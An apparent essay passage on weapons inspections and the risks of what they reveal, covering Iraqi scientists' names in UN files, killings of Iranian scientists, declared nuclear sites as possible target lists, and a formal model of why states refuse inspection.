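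Blix's rule that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors was a direct response to what had happened to UNSCOM. It would have forbidden the 1998 arrangement, in which the United States collected messages under UN cover and decided what to share. But the rule gave inspectors no way to detect a hidden antenna, and it gave governments less reason to help, since they would officially hear nothing back about their tips. UNMOVIC still needed those tips. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix told the Security Council in 2003 that inspectors in a closed society like Iraq needed information from defectors and intelligence agencies but had to examine it critically.

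One tip led Hans Blix's UNMOVIC inspectors to a stash of documents in an Iraqi scientist's home. The find seemed to confirm what intelligence agencies had long said, that Iraq was hiding papers in private houses. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix said that the scientist might equally have taken his work home, and that UNMOVIC never found another such collection.

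## Weapons scientists named in inspection records, 1991–2026

Inspectors began collecting the names of Iraqi weapons scientists in 1991. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Inspectors could blow up a factory, but the people who had run it would still know how to build another. Even after the inspectors had destroyed Iraq's nuclear facilities, exportcontrols.info, a website about nuclear trade, warned that the country still had "its original cadre of scientists and technicians".

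A staff list or payroll shows how large a programme is, who runs it and which specialists it has. It can also help show whether the programme has ended. A team that designed detonators has probably stopped work if its members now work at different universities and cement plants. If they all moved in the same month to a new institute that publishes nothing, inspectors know to visit that institute next. Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, said in a United Nations interview that his colleagues wanted a full picture of each programme so that they would notice anything missing.

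Inspectors use scientists' names to check compliance, but other people want them too. Intelligence recruiters look for scientists with debts, grievances or relatives abroad, and would also be interested in a list of a company's best AI researchers. Sanctions officials must know who owns a bank account before they can freeze it. Assassins need to know whom to kill and where to find them. Inspectors need to know a scientist's job, training and colleagues, but the name of his wife and his car's number plate are useful mainly to people who want to find him or put pressure on him.

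Governments sometimes blame inspectors when their weapons scientists die. The accusation rests on three claims that each need separate evidence: that the scientist's name appeared in inspection records, that it leaked from them, and that the leak led to the death. The first is often easy to show, but the third is very hard.

### The files from the car park

Early on the morning of 23 September 1991, David Kay's team of 44 entered a Baghdad building and found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them that night with some missing. Gallucci, who was there, told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that he had already got some of the most incriminating papers out, by a method he refused to reveal. The next day the inspectors searched a second building and hid documents in their clothes. The Iraqis would not let them leave the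 car park with the papers, and a four-day stand-off began.

Ekéus said the papers included personnel files that identified the key scientists and showed how many people worked in the nuclear programme. The inspectors obtained the names deliberately. Ekéus wanted the papers "to get a picture of the organization, how complex it is", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*.

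Iraq complained at once, in the UN's *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. The foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, wrote in the UN's *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991) that Kay had insisted on information about employees' private and family lives. He said inspectors had also read employees' letters, handled their family photographs and photographed their number plates. Hussein accused Kay of working for American intelligence, and said the purpose was to start a "campaign of terror" against the staff and their families and put their lives in danger.

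In the IAEA's *Letter of 5 December 1991 to the Director General* (1992), Iraq's representative in Vienna repeated that Kay had taken personal files with private data about staff and their families. The representative was protesting an award that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, had given Kay. Blix defended the award in a short reply that did not mention the files. Ekéus's statement establishes that the inspectors had scientists' names. Only Iraq said the files also covered families, though personnel files often do.

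Iraq also had good reason to say that information from the documents had reached Washington before it reached the UN. During the stand-off, the team reported its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992), and the UN later apologised. Hussein wrote in his letter that Ekéus told journalists on 30 September that Washington now had more confidential information than the UN did. Hussein was not a neutral witness, but the apology supports him on the main point.

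Neither account shows that the team sent Washington the personnel files as well as the weapons papers. American intelligence probably learned the names soon, since by Iraq's count 27 of the 44 inspectors were American. In *Interview with David Kay*, Kay and Sutterlin (2000) also discuss the Bahrain debriefings, which Kay defended, arguing that officers who knew what he had found would give him better information for his next visit.

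The claim that the inspectors were endangering lives is much weaker. Hussein did not name anyone who had come to harm, and the December letter did not repeat the claim. He also suggested that inspectors had planted some of the documents. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that these described weapon parts such as firing circuits and neutron initiators. Iraq therefore had an obvious reason to discredit the inspectors who found them.

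Iraqi officials had reason to fear for their weapons scientists' lives. In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working on Iraq's nuclear programme, in a Paris hotel. In March 1990 a gunman in Brussels shot Gerald Bull, a Canadian who was designing an enormous gun for Iraq. Many people suspect Israel in both cases. Both men died before UN inspections in Iraq began, so Iraq's enemies evidently had other ways of finding its experts.

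The UN took more care with its own people, refusing to reveal the backgrounds of its 900 technicians, scientists and analysts, which it said protected them and their families. In the British Parliament, a minister refused to name British inspectors "for reasons of personal security" (Hansard, 1991). Kay thought the secrecy did more harm than good because it confirmed Iraqi suspicions.

According to a UN chronology, Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement. The inspectors agreed to tell Iraq which documents they were taking. This gave Iraq a chance to work out which of its scientists the papers exposed, although the names were no longer secret.

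### Asking scientists to talk alone

Inspectors also use names to decide whom to question. In 1991 Iraqi scientists talked quite freely. Most spoke excellent English, and Kay recalled that they sometimes got caught up in a technical conversation and answered a question fully. Late one night Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the scientist behind the nuclear programme, explained to Kay's team how Iraq would have built a bomb if it had wanted to. Iraq was still denying that it had a weapons programme, but Kay thought nobody could have learned such details from a book.

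Iraqi officials soon insisted that the scientists speak only Arabic and that the government translate. A later UN inspection report described Iraqi answers as vague and general, especially when the questions drew on the confidential papers from Kay's raid. The inspectors had used those papers to decide what to ask, but the Iraqis could also tell from them what the inspectors knew.

In June 1997, the Security Council demanded access to Iraqi officials for interviews, according to a White House chronology. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, allowed inspectors to question anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help interviewees and their families leave the country. It also required Iraq to give inspectors the names of everyone who had worked on its banned weapons.

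*UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reported that inspectors had carried out more than 350 inspections by late January 2003, with unfettered access to Iraqi sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told reporters that Iraq was opening doors but had not supplied the additional evidence he needed, according to RFE/RL. The inspectors had found little in the buildings, so they badly needed people who would talk to them.

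Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January that Iraq had named about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. His inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and none had agreed to talk without an Iraqi official present. Iraq also would not let scientists go abroad for interviews. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) argued that inspectors could get honest answers only outside the country, where Saddam's spies could not listen.

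The scientists were probably afraid of Saddam, but even a scientist with nothing to reveal had a reason to want a witness, because after a private interview he could not prove to the security services that he had kept quiet. An interview abroad was riskier, since a man who left with his wife and children would look like a defector. Blix had doubts about interviews abroad, and said in December 2002 that his commission was not a defection agency.

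By 7 March 2003, UNMOVIC inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted on UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week. No scientist had gone abroad for an interview by the time the American-led invasion began on 20 March.

After the invasion, the scientist Mahdi Obeidi showed American officials centrifuge parts and drawings he had buried in his garden. He might have revealed them earlier if he had been somewhere safe, which is an argument for interviewing scientists abroad. But the parts were left over from the 1991 programme. Iraqi scientists who said in 2003 that the country no longer had banned weapons were largely telling the truth, but they were very hard to believe because they said it in front of their minders.

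### Iranian scientists on UN lists

Iran has gone further than Iraq by blaming inspectors for deaths. The IAEA inspects Iran's nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 2000s it began asking about signs of a secret weapons project. It wanted to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist who had headed a military research centre, but Iran refused.

In March 2007 the Security Council put Fakhrizadeh on a sanctions list, which required governments to freeze his assets. According to his entry in Resolution 1747, the IAEA had asked to interview him and Iran had refused. The list also included Fereydoon Abbasi, a defence ministry scientist who worked closely with him. The IAEA named Fakhrizadeh again in its November 2011 report on the weapons project. His name had become public partly because the IAEA had asked to interview him, but through an official decision rather than a leak.

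Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians with scientific or technical jobs. A bomb killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist, outside his home in January 2010. That November, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to two cars, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Abbasi. A gunman shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and another car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility for these attacks at the time.

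Of the five men attacked by 2012, only Abbasi was on the UN sanctions list, so the attackers could not have picked the other four from it. Iran argues that they also used confidential IAEA information. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers had probably used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews with scientists. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, denied that the agency had released Ahmadi Roshan's name. If Ahmadi Roshan had met inspectors, they might well have recorded his name, but a record would not show that the name had leaked.

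Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and this time it announced that it was killing scientists. Its ambassador to France said it had killed at least 14. Some died in their homes. Abbasi was among the dead, but his old UN listing can hardly have mattered by then, because he had run Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and sat in parliament.

Just before the bombing, Iranian media reported that Iran's intelligence ministry had obtained Israeli documents. The documents reportedly showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. This is the most direct form of the accusation because it covers both the leak and the deaths, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed it.

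Israel had other sources. In January 2018 its agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took an archive of the weapons project. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the archive contained 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. When he presented it on television that April, he told viewers to remember Fakhrizadeh's name. The archive could have helped Israel choose its targets in 2020 and 2025, but it cannot explain the attacks of 2010–2012, which happened before Israel obtained it.

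Iran's explanation for the earliest of those attacks, the killing of Ali-Mohammadi, did not depend on inspectors. In 2012 Iran hanged Majid Jamali Fashi for the killing, after he confessed on television to working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A prisoner's televised confession is poor evidence, but Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari were both university professors, and a foreign service could have learned their names from published papers or from colleagues.

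To kill a man at home, the killers had to know his current address as well as his name, and be fairly sure he was there. The IAEA was less likely to have such details than Kay's team had been in Iraq, because its ordinary inspections in Iran dealt with nuclear material and gave it no power to take staff files. Inspection information may still have contributed to some of the deaths, but there is no good public evidence that it did.

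### The limits of confidentiality

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. The agency's standard inspection agreement also bars it from giving such information to other states, except for specific information that its board of governors needs. The board's members are governments, so some information can reach a rival without anyone breaking the rules.

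Kay had a low opinion of UN secrecy and said there was "no security system". After each mission in Iraq, the IAEA made its formal report available to every member state. Kay's secretary kept track of who asked for copies, and Iraq and Iran were always the first two.

In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Israeli intelligence might also have obtained such documents, but the leak the agency has documented was to Iran.

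Powerful governments can also insist on getting records. In December 2002 Iraq delivered an 11,807-page declaration of its weapons programmes. ElBaradei resisted giving members of the Security Council the nuclear documents because those documents might help other countries build a bomb, according to the Minnesota Daily's *U.S. Scrambles to Control Access to Iraq Weapons*. After a weekend of American diplomacy, Washington got the complete original declaration. Wright and Farley reported in *U.S. Takes the Lead on Analyzing Iraq Weapons Tome* that American experts began analyzing it while the UN's specialists were still waiting for their copy.

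Ritter's account of UNSCOM suggests that rules also do little to limit what inspectors tell their governments when they get home. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) that the IAEA had sent 34 teams to Iraq by July 1997, with an average of 16 inspectors each. That makes about 540 places on the teams. Some people went more than once, but many inspectors could still have passed on a scientist's name.

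### Iran suspends cooperation

On 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire with Israel, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. It required the Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections and demanded guarantees for the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The agency withdrew its remaining inspectors from Iran on 4 July.

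After so many deaths, the fear for the scientists was probably sincere. But the law also stopped the agency from checking what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium without knowing who enriched it, so keeping them away from the stockpile did little to keep the scientists' names secret.

Inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor, and on 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming other inspections. On 20 November the agency's board demanded information about the uranium and the bombed sites, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. By then the agency had carried out about a dozen inspections since the war, but none at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

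## Declared sites as target lists, 1991–2026

Iran's 2025 law demanded guarantees for nuclear sites as well as scientists. Iran had declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow to the IAEA, and Israeli and American aircraft bombed them that June. The attackers could have found both plants without the declarations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, before Iran declared it, and Western intelligence agencies had found Fordow before Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009.

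The argument that a declaration doubles as a target list is stronger when the declaration contains something the adversary does not know. An attacker can use coordinates to aim, but a description of what each site does can be more useful, because satellite photographs of a dozen similar sheds may not show which one makes a part that every warhead needs. An attacker with a complete list can also work out which sites would be hardest to replace.

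Suppose a country has 20 missiles hidden among 100 shelters, and its enemy has 40 warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying the shelter it is aimed at. Without knowing which shelters are full, the enemy can attack 40 of them and will destroy about seven missiles on average. With a list of the full shelters, it can aim two warheads at each missile and has roughly an 80 percent chance of destroying all 20. If the country also has missiles on submarines at sea, it would still lose just as many missiles on land, but the enemy could no longer expect to escape retaliation.

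A list of declared sites is most dangerous to a state that has few weapons, relies on hiding them and faces an enemy able to strike them. It adds little when the sites are already visible from space, as power reactors and large data centres are. Truck-mounted missiles fall in between, because a list of their bases stays accurate for years but a list of their positions may be out of date within hours.

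### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq is a weaker example of the target-list fear than it first appears, because the Iraqi officials quoted in *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) mostly express a different fear. Tariq Aziz thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack, and that pretext would not depend on where the weapons were. The book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, does mention the view that asking for lists of former weapons sites was like asking for a list of targets for air strikes. Pauly also argues more generally that governments under threat hesitate to make concessions partly because these may reveal something new and invite more threats.

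In the spring of 1991, Hussein Kamel told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to write only about activities that were "known already". Inspectors later said they would destroy the eight buildings at Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on the design of a bomb, unless they got better answers about the site. Saddam let them do it, evidently because he feared the admission more than the loss of the buildings.

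Pauly finds more support for the idea that American demands threatened Saddam's rule after 1998, when removing him became declared American policy. Even then, a list of abandoned weapons factories would have been of limited use for a bombing campaign. Few of the Desert Fox targets were weapons sites, and Iraq had more reason to worry about what inspectors were learning about Saddam's guards.

North Korea made the argument much more directly. After Kim Jong Un met President Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018, American officials wanted a written account of his warheads, missiles and production sites at the start of any disarmament process. According to Kile's *North Korean–United States nuclear diplomacy*, Kim repeatedly refused to provide one without a permanent peace treaty, arguing that the account would give an enemy a list of targets.

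Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, asked for the list again in Pyongyang that October. Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list* reports that Kim refused and demanded a declaration ending the Korean War, which had stopped in 1953 with only an armistice. Sputnik's *Kim Refuses to Provide Lists of Nuclear Sites to US* (2018), citing a Japanese newspaper, reports that Kim explained his refusal by saying that the two countries did not trust each other, so Washington would not believe even a partial list.

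American intelligence already suspected that North Korea had undisclosed production sites, and would have compared any declaration with its own estimates. If the list had been shorter than those estimates, it would have looked like cheating. A full list would have given American war planners targets they didn't know about, and Kim could still have been accused of hiding other weapons.

At the second Trump-Kim summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle all its nuclear material production at Yongbyon, with American experts taking part. Satellites had watched Yongbyon for decades, so Kim was offering to open the site where secrecy mattered least. The target-list argument predicts such an offer, but so does a simpler explanation, that Kim wanted to keep his weapons and was willing to trade away an old factory. The summit failed over how much sanctions relief Yongbyon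 was worth, and the talks never really tested whether North Korea would provide the inventory.

By then Washington had become more flexible about timing. Stephen Biegun, its envoy, said in a speech at Stanford that the United States would get a comprehensive declaration "at some point", according to The Korea Post. A late declaration is less dangerous to the host because fewer weapons are left to hit. Molotov had used similar reasoning about aerial photography in 1955. But inspectors then spend the early years without a baseline and cannot tell whether the host is dismantling most of its weapons or a few.

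### China's case for secrecy

China has long argued that openness harms a weaker nuclear power more than a stronger one. In 2020, when the Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia, outside researchers estimated that China had a little over 300 warheads and the United States almost 6,000. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would happily take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Chinese officials prefer to be open about intentions, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

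China has a sound military argument for keeping its missile numbers and locations secret. A country with a small arsenal can deter a country with a larger one if the latter doubts that it could find every missile. Declaring the number of missiles and their bases would reduce that doubt. An equally detailed American declaration would do China little good, because China could not destroy the American arsenal anyway.

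The argument has become less persuasive as China's arsenal has grown and its submarines and mobile missiles have improved. Secrecy also protects less than it did. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 200 new missile silos in China's western deserts. They could not see which silos contained missiles, so a declaration would still have revealed something important, but by building in open desert China had already accepted that its enemies would know where the silos were.

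### India and Pakistan's lists

Every January, India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear facilities are, even though they have fought several wars and Pakistan's conventional forces are much weaker than India's.

The practice grew out of fear of an attack. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its enrichment plants. In Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer an attack with strikes on nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to Mehmood (2024) in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack such sites, and their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988.

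The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has three articles. Each country promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. Each must also give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever they change. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any place that holds nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material.

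Declarations in most arms control agreements help the recipient check what the declaring state is doing, but the lists that India and Pakistan exchange help the recipient keep its own promise not to attack the listed sites, because an air force cannot avoid a site it does not know about. Mehmood presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their weapons systems as places not to hit, though he cannot confirm it. The agreement provides for no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to implement the agreement, but India suspected that this would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped the clause.

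One critic, Julian Spencer-Churchill, told Mehmood that the lists could help an aggressor launch a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that this would be possible only if the lists were complete, precise and unavailable from other sources, and if the attacker could destroy everything before the other side retaliated. He points out that the 1999 lists, the only ones the public can read, give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds.

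A minute of latitude is just under two kilometres, so rounding to the nearest minute can misplace a site by about a kilometre in each direction. Mehmood allows for more error because the coordinates may mark only the middle of a protected area. He estimates that a site could be up to six kilometres from its listed coordinates, anywhere in an area of 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two countries give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

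The imprecision would stop someone from using the list directly to target a missile, but it is weak protection against an analyst with satellite pictures, who could search 113 square kilometres for a reactor fairly quickly. The list's omissions probably protect the two countries more. The definition does not mention missiles or aircraft, so neither country has to list the launchers it would use to retaliate. Mehmood also believes that each may omit any nuclear site it wants to keep secret. That reading is generous, since the text requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" without exception, but neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the rule.

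The exchanges began in 1992 and continued after the Kargil war of 1999 and during the military standoff of 2001–2002. In May 2025 India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on Pakistan that led to four days of fighting. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that the two countries still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th consecutive year.

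Mehmood credits the agreement with making both countries feel safer, and notes that neither has ever attacked the other's nuclear sites. Fear of retaliation could explain the lack of attacks equally well. The agreement did not prevent a scare in May 1998, when Pakistan, about to test nuclear weapons, warned India not to attack its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by the agreement, a specific commitment it could repeat even though the lists had not removed Pakistan's suspicion.

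In 1994 and 1998, India also proposed extending the promise to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused because threatening those targets helped it deter India's larger army. It asked India to pull back troops and long-range weapons first. The nuclear lists have lasted partly because both countries have reactors to protect and neither needs to threaten the other's to defend itself.

### Open Skies becomes routine

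In 1955, Eisenhower proposed aerial inspection and a complete exchange of military blueprints. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 included the flights but not the blueprint exchange. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the treaty took effect in January 2002, and its 34 members had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, or more than 80 a year.

The treaty limited the detail of the images an aircraft could collect, but the host could not close any part of its territory to flights. Photographs and video could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, and infrared images no smaller than 50 (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The host had 72 hours' notice before the aircraft arrived and could ask for a different route because of weather or safety. Host officials flew on the aircraft, and other treaty members could obtain the images.

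A host could use the notice to stop a sensitive exercise or put equipment under cover, but it could not move infrastructure such as power stations. This may be why American complaints came to centre on infrastructure. In 2016 Russia applied to use a digital camera over the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia could get "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports, according to Defense News (2016). He said he would love to deny Russia the flights.

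Other officers disagreed about how much this mattered. The Federation of American Scientists published two answers to the same question from a congressman. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, worried that the Russians might keep the raw data and later sharpen the images beyond the treaty's limit, though he did not say they had done so. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's nuclear missile programme, thought the pictures were similar to commercial satellite images and added only slightly to what Russia could already collect.

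When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the flights to help it target infrastructure with conventional missiles. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Christopher Ford, a State Department official, would not give details and conceded that such use was not a violation "per se". Lawfare's *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why* found little public evidence for the charge.

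The administration's other argument made the charge harder to believe. Marshall Billingslea, its arms control envoy, said that anyone could now download commercial satellite pictures in seconds. Critics asked what Russia could then be getting from the flights that it couldn't get elsewhere. Both of the administration's claims could be partly true, since an aircraft can fly under clouds and follow a pipeline for hundreds of miles in one pass. But Russia had its own satellites, so the flights can hardly have been its main source of information on American power stations.

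The United States also collected collateral information. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that American and allied flights had photographed Russian railways, which helped analysts understand how Russia might transport nuclear warheads. The flights had also previewed sites that Americans would later inspect under nuclear treaties. The United States had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States, so if mapping infrastructure was an abuse of the treaty, the United States had committed it more often.

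Russia had also limited flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres after a Polish flight criss-crossed it in 2014. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii and its missile defence base in Alaska. Each restriction let the other side see a little less and gave it another reason to doubt that the treaty was worth keeping.

The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies on 22 November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's NATO allies could still photograph Russia. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow demanded written promises that the allies would not give Washington the pictures and would let Russia fly over American bases in Europe. In December it gave them until 1 January 2021 to agree. Sixteen European countries rejected the ultimatum but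 offered to keep talking, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

The treaty already barred members from passing data to outsiders, so Russia was largely asking them to strengthen a promise they had already made. Its suspicion was reasonable, because NATO countries routinely share intelligence and Russia had no way to check. But Russian officials also said they might stay if the United States came back, which would have given Washington every picture openly. They seem to have objected more to losing the right to observe the United States than to Americans seeing Russia.

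### New START

The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, required Russia and the United States to exchange far more sensitive information. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, each gave the other a database of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types, numbers and bases. They also notified each other when weapons moved between bases, entered service or were destroyed, and had exchanged more than 25,000 such notices by early 2023. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year to check samples of the data.

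The declared sites were close to a complete list of the most important targets. Both governments could tolerate this because each had submarines at sea, and Russia also had missiles on trucks. The data showed each submarine's home port and each truck's base, but neither country had to report where submarines or trucks were on patrol. Satellites had long since located the silos. The governments published totals but not coordinates or site diagrams.

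The arrangement broke down in stages, beginning when Covid-19 halted inspections in March 2020. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions, visa rules and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling and gave the Americans a one-sided advantage. American officials denied there was any such obstacle.

On 21 February 2023, nearly a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and that the treaty ignored British and French weapons. He also said that NATO specialists had helped Ukraine prepare drones for attacks on Russian bomber bases, and called it absurd to let Americans inspect those bases. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels twice in December 2022.

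The complaint about the bases is a version of the target-list argument and has some merit. Washington was giving Ukraine intelligence, and a notice that bombers had moved from Engels to another base could have helped the people planning the next attack. But Engels had been a bomber base for decades, and anyone could find it on a map. Putin's other reasons had nothing to do with inspectors, and he probably also hoped to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

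Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped supplying the data that would have shown it was doing so. The United States withheld its own database that March and most of its notifications from June. As Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the last binding arrangement for openness about the two countries' strategic forces.

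### Which lists governments will share

These exchanges were probably possible mainly because each side's forces could survive an attack. The United States and Russia could list their bases because neither could destroy the other's submarines, and India and Pakistan leave their launchers off the lists. Kim had no comparable protection. If China's reluctance rests mainly on the vulnerability of a small force, it should ease as the force grows. If it doesn't, China must also have other reasons for its reluctance.

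States also care about symmetry, which identical rules do not guarantee. Russia left Open Skies after losing the right to fly over the United States, and in 2022 it complained that only American inspectors could travel. China objects that equal disclosure would have unequal effects.

Confidentiality offers limited protection, because the country that receives a list is usually the one most likely to attack. Confidentiality can still keep the information from third parties. Russia worried about third parties in 2020, when it feared that NATO allies would pass on pictures, and again in 2023, when Ukraine was attacking its bases.

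A promise not to attack declared sites addresses the danger directly, but an attacker can break it quickly. It works best when an attack would bring serious harm to the attacker anyway, as it would for India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other's reactors. Kim sought a similar promise when he demanded a peace treaty before providing an inventory. Washington wanted the inventory first, partly to learn what North Korea had before agreeing to peace.

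## Theories of why states refuse inspection, 2018–2026

Kim Jong Un may have refused to list his weapons because he feared an attack or because he meant to keep them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Political scientists have tried to explain when a state that is willing to disarm would still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) gives the most complete answer, building partly on Gregory Koblentz's 2018 study of Saddam Hussein and the inspectors.

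The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and Coe and Vaynman ask why, since rivals could often reach the same political settlement without buying the weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, so a theory has to explain why states refuse them.

### The model

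The model has two states, an inspecting side and a host, which bargain over something worth 1 in each period. In each period the inspecting side either offers a way to divide it or takes a costly action, which could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, a coup or an arms build-up of its own. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to work on a new weapon.

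Four things determine what happens:

- Arming costs the host k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Both numbers are small because the periods are short. Everyone learns at once when the weapon is ready.
- The inspecting side detects an attempt to arm with probability τc if it has no access and τo if it has access. Access never makes detection less likely, and there are no false alarms.
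- Both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the current one.
- A new weapon improves the host's prospects in a conflict and worsens the inspecting side's. Access can do the opposite, because inspectors may learn things that help their government fight the host or build better weapons than it has.

Without a deal, the host arms and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the host refuses access only because access would leave it weaker in a conflict, not to hide the weapons work, which both sides already know about.

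For a deal to work, the host must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. This is the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict and arming, which is the most the inspecting side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the host would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light and the host loses it. This happens if the weapon succeeds, or if it fails and the inspecting side detects the attempt. If the chance of success (λ) is 0.1 and the chance of detecting a failed attempt (τ) is 0.5, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. The right-hand side is the expected gain from one period of cheating, minus its cost.

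If satellites and spies give a high enough τc, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need τo, and a further condition applies. The inspecting side must prefer the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and the host must prefer it to expelling them and arming openly. This is the security requirement:

1 + δF + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

F is the value of a conflict to the inspecting side once it has had access. E is the host's expected value from expelling the inspectors and arming. It equals −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C], where N is the host's value once armed and C is its value without a deal if the attempt fails. The 1 on the left is the current period's prize, and 1/(1 − δ) is the value of receiving 1 every period forever. More access raises F, so the inequality fails at some level of τo.

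The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no inspection treaty is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

The appendix proves both inequalities, with two small errors that don't change the results. One line gives the inspecting side's conflict value instead of the host's. Another step omits the head start a host gets by expelling inspectors and arming before anyone can react, but this head start is negligible when periods are short, as the model assumes.

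In the model, a deal is always possible if access reveals nothing of military value, even with a host that could arm very quickly. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating at once, so the inspecting side would be no worse off than if it had never signed. In a version where both states can arm and inspect each other, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

### An invented example

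This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. Inspectors catch a violation with probability p. A host that cheats gains 10 if they miss the violation and loses 10 if they catch it, so the host will comply only if p is above 0.5.

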